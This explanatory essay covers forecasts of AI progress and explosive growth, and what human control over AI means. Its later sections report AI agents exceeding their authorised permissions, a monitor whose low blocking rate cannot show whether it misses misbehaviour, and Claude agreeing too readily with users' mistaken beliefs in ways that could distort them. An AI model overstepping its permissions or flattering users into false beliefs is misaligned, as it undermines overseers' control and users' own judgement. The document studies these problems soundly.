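*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits three periods of steady growth to estimates of world output over two million years, and calls them hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, another hundredfold acceleration would cut the doubling time to about 55 days. Growth by a factor of a few hundred takes eight or nine doublings, or 120 to 135 years at the industrial pace, so a fourth period could begin this century.

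Hanson thought the data suggested this only weakly. The three periods contain just two accelerations, so the forecast is sensitive to how he fitted the curve. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had estimated that the next doubling time would be anywhere between one month and four years.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate periods with a single equation in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020):

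dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is world output, a sets the pace, and b measures how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and output doubles at regular intervals. If b is above zero, every doubling takes less time than the one before. With b at 1, for example, doublings might take 16 years, then 8, 4, 2 and so on. Those numbers add up to 32, so infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. The general solution is:

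Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

Y₀ is output at the start. The bracket reaches zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b), and at that moment output is infinite.

Growth could accelerate like this because everyone can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles the first three, output doubles, as if somebody had built a second economy beside the first. If it also doubles technology, output doubles again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36.

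Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues, and fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he estimates b at 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must leave out something that would matter before output became infinite. For instance, inventions take time to spread, and factories need energy and materials. When Roodman added a natural resource that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He takes the infinite result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might grow enormously or crash. He considers AI the most likely cause of explosive growth.

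The economy is already growing more slowly than the curve requires. With b at 0.55 and infinity reached in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, but it averaged about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used the same kind of equation to predict, half-jokingly, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Here too growth fell short, as the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

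Falling birth rates may explain both failures. For most of history, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, but now richer families have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, after ten millennia in which world growth accelerated. AI that could do research might restart the acceleration, because companies could use the proceeds of growth to build more such AI. The date of the explosion would then depend on when such AI arrives, which forecasters can't infer from a curve of past output.

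Some economists doubt that even steady exponential growth is normal. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (*Is Growth Additive?*, 2026) find that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after fifty years, whereas 2% annual growth would take it to 269. They studied modern economies, so their result is weak evidence about the Stone Age, but it is another reason not to extend Roodman's curve.

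### Extending the trend in task horizons

METR measures AI directly. Its task horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then has an AI system try each task several times and fits a curve to the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A simple version of the curve is:

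p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.84, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That last figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. A programmer who can see at once whether the code works may accept 50%, but a hospital would need a higher rate.

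*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)).

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to one month | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
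|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so a very capable system's score depends on a handful of them. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

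An error of that size hardly matters to the forecast, because a horizon 30% lower would delay each date by half a doubling, or two to four months. The choice of tasks matters far more. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap persisted, AI would reach a month-long horizon on such work between 21 months and almost four years later than the table shows.

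A month-long horizon also wouldn't mean that AI could do a month of somebody's job. METR's times are based on how long tasks take capable people who are new to the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI systems do worse on messier work. Companies could also tune their systems to the test, since the topics are public. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the range that mattered most, one to four hours, contained just 14 tasks.

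METR tried other curves on its early data, and steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the pace will continue once AI does much of the research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If better AI makes researchers more productive, they will build still better AI sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this process would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and compute. In a simplified form, their condition is:

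r × e × c > 1

- **r** is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set r at 1.
- **c** measures how much better algorithms raise AI's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At their value of 6.5, tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- **e** is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the index.

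The condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Almost nobody has measured e, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts e at about 9% a point.

At 9%, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would speed up progress considerably, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last unless the product were above 1, in which case the rounds would grow.

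Small changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Changing only that input would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9% for e. If Anthropic's staff had gained all their extra productivity during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent value of e would be about 17%, above the original threshold of 15%. Other corrections would strengthen the original conclusion. The staff probably overestimated their gains, and if research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%.

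In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting a date.

An acceleration could also stall. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. METR tested six AI models on a program that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR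 introduces a new metric*.

Faster AI research would not necessarily mean faster progress everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues think progress would probably speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. AI could become very good at making AI training cheaper while remaining mediocre at running a hotel.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would require. Any errors in METR's measurements therefore affect the forecast, and its agreement with the trend in horizons isn't independent confirmation.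 By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier.

### Asking experts

Survey respondents can consider things that no equation includes, such as politics, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and others when machines would be able to do so in every occupation.

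| Survey | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI outdoes top professionals in non-physical work, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

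An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the median answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations is therefore hard to justify. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would use them for, but people asked about occupations may still have thought about how slowly society would replace surgeons and judges. Or people asked about tasks may have pictured a list of short exercises. Quoting only one of the two medians can make the same respondents look alarmed or relaxed.

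The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a more precise question, in which AGI had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition leaves out plumbing and most of nursing, so it requires much less than the ability to do all economically valuable work.

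The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The typical expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Under the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, which is about 60% overall. If the probability rises evenly between those two years, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The institute also asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which is slightly different from asking whether AGI would exist. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first account of the panel after readers found a mistake in how it had presented forecasts on a similar question about the panel's own future judgement.

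Experts disagree so much that a median forecast can mislead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Experts also expect slower progress than the trend implies. The median expert thought AI would probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) chose 2028. Steady doubling from May's horizon of 3.1 hours would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. The panel may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but its near-term forecasts already look low. Experts expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR published the 3.1-hour result while the survey was still open.

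### Scenarios and chains of probabilities

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to check it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. When the scenario came out, the events it set in 2027 were 21 to 33 months away. At 65% of the pace, they would take 32 to 51 months and happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

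That 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted, but scores on a coding test rose much more slowly. The group graded its own predictions, and the average also depends on how it weighted them. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute. For task horizons, progress was either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, because the graph the group originally published contained a mistake.

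AI 2027 did not represent the views of everyone who worked on its forecasts. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

Splitting an event into steps can cause the opposite mistake. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that AGI would transform the economy by 2043. They listed ten conditions that all had to be met, including cheap enough computing, good robots and no major war, and gave each a probability between 16% and 95%. The product was 0.4%.

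The arithmetic is correct, but small errors in the estimates compound. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points, with a ceiling of 100%, would raise the result to 2.3%, almost six times the original. People are also likely to guess too low, because each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose five steps each have a 70% chance when considered alone, which multiplies to 17%. Once cheap, fast-learning AI exists, though, it will be easier to raise money for chips and robots. If the first success lifts each remaining step to 90%, the result is 46%.

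A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of a list of steps also assumes only one route to the outcome. AI that ran laboratories and offices might transform the economy without good robots, and multiplying in the chance of good robots leaves out that possibility. Listing the steps is still useful because it shows which ones two people disagree about. Forecasters who do this should also estimate the probability of the whole event directly, then try to explain any difference between that estimate and the product.

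### How the forecasts have done

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, even over short periods.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Subject experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | The same |
| AI 2027 | 85% on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
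| Survey of forecasters | 88% on the same test by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| AI 2027 | $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI | About $20 billion |

The Olympiad forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute (2025). An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so one surprise is only weak evidence of bad forecasting. But forecasters in the survey also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, and the 2026 panel seems to have underestimated task horizons. The main overestimate was on the coding test, which OpenAI has since said is no longer a good measure of coding ability.

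Few forecasters keep a long public record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, mostly about the following year. By its own count, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't. This hit rate means little without the probabilities the writers had in mind, because it would be poor for predictions they thought nearly certain and good for long shots. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

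Kokotajlo has a better claim to foresight than most. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could mistake the scenario for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. One accurate scenario is also weaker evidence than a good record over hundreds of questions, because many people write scenarios and readers remember the ones that came true.

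For the next year or two, the trend in task horizons seems to be the best guide to how AI will do on well-defined software tasks, because METR measures it often and can quickly detect changes. None of the methods has a record of predicting AGI, and success with one-year forecasts is only weak evidence that forecasts for 2050 will be accurate.

### From capabilities to wages and power

A company can test what a new model can do within days, and METR can run the same tasks on the next one. But nobody can test in advance whether hospitals will buy a model, because that depends on its price, the law, who is liable for mistakes, and whether patients accept it. A forecast of adoption therefore has to predict these factors as well as capability.

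The delay between advances in AI and their economic effects can be long. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, even though AI's capabilities had improved enormously in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three years.

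Wages are harder still to forecast, because the wage models allow either a rise or a fall even when the date of full automation is fixed. Political influence has no agreed unit of measurement. A forecaster could predict whether a country will hold elections in 2050 more easily than how much the votes will matter.

A forecast date for one event can't be used as the date for another. If AI reaches a month-long task horizon in 2027, METR's trend will have held, but the claim that most people will be out of work soon afterwards will still need separate evidence.

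### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts of AI progress can affect the progress they predict, because they reach the people who decide what to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their work largely with investors' money, not current revenue. Investors who expect the trend to continue pay for the chips that keep it going. If they lost confidence, the companies would buy fewer chips, progress would slow, and the pessimists would seem to have been right. The trend in task horizons therefore partly reflects what investors believed.

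Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Some of the people who forecast rapid progress want to slow it down, and the AI Futures Project publishes proposals for regulation alongside its forecasts. If governments acted on its warnings and superintelligence didn't arrive, the forecast would look wrong even if it had accurately described what would have happened otherwise. Roodman's model can't represent this, because it fixes in advance how the economy responds to its own growth. The 2026 slowdowns were too short to affect the trends much, but a long one would make the trends hard to interpret.

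Workers may react as well. If students believe that AI will soon write all software, fewer will train as programmers. A shortage could then raise programmers' pay or push companies to automate faster.

Forecasters can deal with some of this by giving separate probabilities for different responses. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments do nothing and a 15% chance if they limit training, and that there is a 60% chance they will limit it. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15%, or 25%. An investor might want only that number, but a government deciding whether to limit training needs the 40% and the 15%.

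## How human agency and control are judged

Giving separate probabilities for different policies is useful only if somebody can still choose between them. People disagree about whether humans have that kind of control over AI partly because "control" has at least four senses.

- Formal authority: the law or an organisation's rules give a person the right to decide.
- Causal influence: the outcome would have been different if she had chosen differently.
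- Informed choice: she understands the decision and has at least two options that she could really get and that differ in ways she cares about.
- Reversibility: she can undo the decision later at a price she can bear.

### A king, a passenger and an electorate

In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused, on grounds of conscience, to sign a law allowing abortion. The government declared him temporarily unable to reign, ministers signed the law in his place, and parliament restored his powers within two days. He had formal authority and fully understood the law, but his refusal changed only who signed it.

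A taxi passenger who agrees with every turn the driver suggests may or may not control the route. If the driver would have gone another way had she asked, she has causal influence and hasn't needed to use it. If he would have ignored her, she has none, though the journey looks the same. The philosopher John Locke made a similar point in 1690 about a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and gladly stays to talk without knowing that he can't leave.

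The hardest case is a prosperous country where officials count every vote honestly but AI drafts every bill, party programme and referendum question. The voters have formal authority, and their votes decide which option wins. But whoever writes the options may have more influence than the people who choose between them, as the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose most voters want to spend $100 a head on schools, and spending will fall to $40 if they reject the proposal in front of them. They will accept anything closer to $100 than $40 is, so a drafter who likes spending can get almost $160. In general, if voters want m and a rejection leaves them with a lower amount r, the drafter can get up to:

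2m − r

The person who drafts a proposal can get more of what they want when the result of voting no is worse. For example, if a no vote meant switching off the AI that ran the hospitals, people might accept nearly any proposal.

AI drafting of laws would not by itself take away people's control, because civil servants and lawyers already draft most laws and few voters read them. Whether people can add options of their own matters more. In Switzerland, citizens who collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on their own constitutional amendment. Voters with such a right and advisers independent of the drafter could make an informed choice even if AI wrote everything else.

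| Case | Formal authority | Causal influence | Informed choice | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial monarch | Yes | Almost none | Informed, but no real option | No |
| Passenger whose driver would listen | Yes, as the customer | Yes | If she knows the city | Usually |
| Passenger whose driver would not listen | Yes, as the customer | None | No | No |
| Voters who can choose only from AI's options | Yes | Only over which option wins | Only if the options really differ and voters can check them | Only if they can manage without the AI |

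A country's prosperity does not count toward any of the four columns. Citizens of the small Gulf states, for example, live comfortably but have almost no power.

### Whether humanity ever controlled technology

People can't lose control they never had. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner used the term "technological drift" for what happens when people introduce many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and these interact in ways nobody anticipated. Drift results from people's choices, and they could reduce it by looking further ahead, so the idea isn't fatalistic.

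The American chemist Thomas Midgley contributed to two clear cases. In 1921 he found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and a few years later he helped develop CFCs, gases that made refrigerators safer. Doctors warned about lead almost from the start, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Nobody knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer until chemists warned of it in 1974. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987 and have since phased out almost all of them.

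In 1930, no institution had the authority to decide on CFCs for the whole world, and nobody knew enough about their effect on the ozone layer to make an informed choice. People could still correct the mistake once they noticed it. Humanity has therefore never controlled technology as a whole in all four senses, but it has sometimes been able to reverse its choices. Reversibility is a more realistic standard for judging AI than an imagined past in which people deliberately chose their technologies.

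The case also involves individual, corporate and collective agency. Midgley chose what to work on, and his employer, General Motors, successfully pursued its plans, but no person or company chose to damage the ozone layer. Only governments acting together could stop the damage. Similarly, an AI engineer can resign and an AI company can cancel a model, but neither can decide for humanity whether AGI will exist. A small group can also hold collective agency if it governs everyone else.

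Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize essay ignores how agency at the largest scale could change. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he thinks a civilisation could become better at acting intentionally and could then choose which technologies to pursue. But if better institutions take a century to develop and AGI takes twenty years, the institutions will come too late. Existing institutions can sometimes act quickly enough. Governments went from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty in only 13 years, though few companies made CFCs and substitutes were within reach.

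### How much AI research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

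Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

The index mainly measures who does the work, not who controls it. Claude could lead every task in this sense while people chose all the goals and could stop any project. The figure could also stay at 26% while supervisors gradually stopped understanding the work.

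Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work, and the raters misjudged one task in ten in each direction. They would then report:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

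But raters who made that many mistakes in February would have reported at least 10%, and they reported less than 1%. The increase is therefore probably real, unless the raters' standards changed in between.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities, which is a statement about formal authority. If researchers nearly always picked the top project from a list that AI ranked, they would be setting priorities much as the passenger chooses her route. We would need to know what happened when they picked a different project to tell whether they had causal influence.

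Anthropic has also published figures on oversight, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its compute, as well as how much research AI does. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before the agents could carry them out, and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

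Since the second system flags one or two records in every thousand, people see only about one in every one or two million. That may be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases. The low blocking rate isn't enough to tell whether they do, because it would be equally low whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed most of their misbehaviour. AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do on several occasions in 2026, so nobody can assume that agents will stay within their permissions.

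Outsiders know much less than the companies about the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR had much better access to Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is a poor warning if experts with private data can't be sure whether a company has passed it.

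Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. His reason is sensible, but voters and legislators who wanted to decide how fast AI should develop would have to do so without those details.

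### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

People can also lose control as individuals, by letting a chatbot shape what they believe or do. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

One definition calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above nature against her own values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her view.

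Deferring to somebody doesn't in itself count as disempowerment, because a patient can follow her doctor's advice and still act on her own values. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count either. Somebody who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars hasn't lost anything she needs to live by her values.

A conversation seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret over a message Claude had written.

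| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs of value judgements actually distorted | None found |

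The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In the worrying cases, Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed too readily with what people already believed, for example that relatives or the government were spying on them.

These rates are uncertain because a model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so random guesses would be that close at least half the time. Mistakes also matter more for rare events. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. On the other hand, an initial filter removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret taking Claude's advice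 may never return to say so. The researchers therefore think they probably underestimated how often disempowerment actually happened.

The 0.076% rate is per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had 1,000 of them in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one severe case. The risk is probably concentrated among vulnerable people, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them many times.

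In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who left ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval is evidently a poor test of whether users are in control.

### What a test of lost control would record

A usable test would have to show what happens when people disagree with AI, and whether they can still tell when they should.

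| What to record | Sense of control | Sign that people have lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that AI agents take without permission | Formal authority | They become common and nobody can stop them |
| What happens after people reject AI's advice | Causal influence | The outcome is the same |
| How many planted mistakes human reviewers catch | Informed choice | They approve most of them |
| Whether people's own proposals ever win | Informed choice | Only options drafted by AI do |
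| The time and cost of going back to the previous system | Reversibility | The organisation can't function without the AI |

Airports test security staff by showing them fake images of weapons among the real X-rays. An AI company could test the people who approve its agents' work in the same way, by planting errors among the proposals they review. Suppose a supervisor approves 99 of every 100 real proposals. If she also catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the AI is probably doing good work, but if she catches only two, she is approving proposals without checking them.

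Companies could test reversibility by having a team work without AI for a week every few months. OpenAI's September pause showed only that a company can briefly stop training its best models, which is easier than running the company without them. A country can't switch off its AI as an experiment, but it could study what happened when its AI systems broke down, or after parliament repealed a law that AI had drafted.

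*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes recording, among other things, how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital, and how often AI subverts its instructions. If there were ten times as much work to check and people spent the same total hours checking it, they would have a tenth as much time for each piece. Better tools might make up for the lost time, and the planted mistakes would show whether they had.

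Someone independent of the company should collect these records and set the failing scores in advance. Otherwise, the company could decide afterwards that its results were good enough. One bad result would mean little, because the supervisor may just have been tired. But if a company kept failing for a year, and could neither find people able to pass nor go back to working without the AI, its managers would have no more control over that work than Baudouin had over the abortion law.
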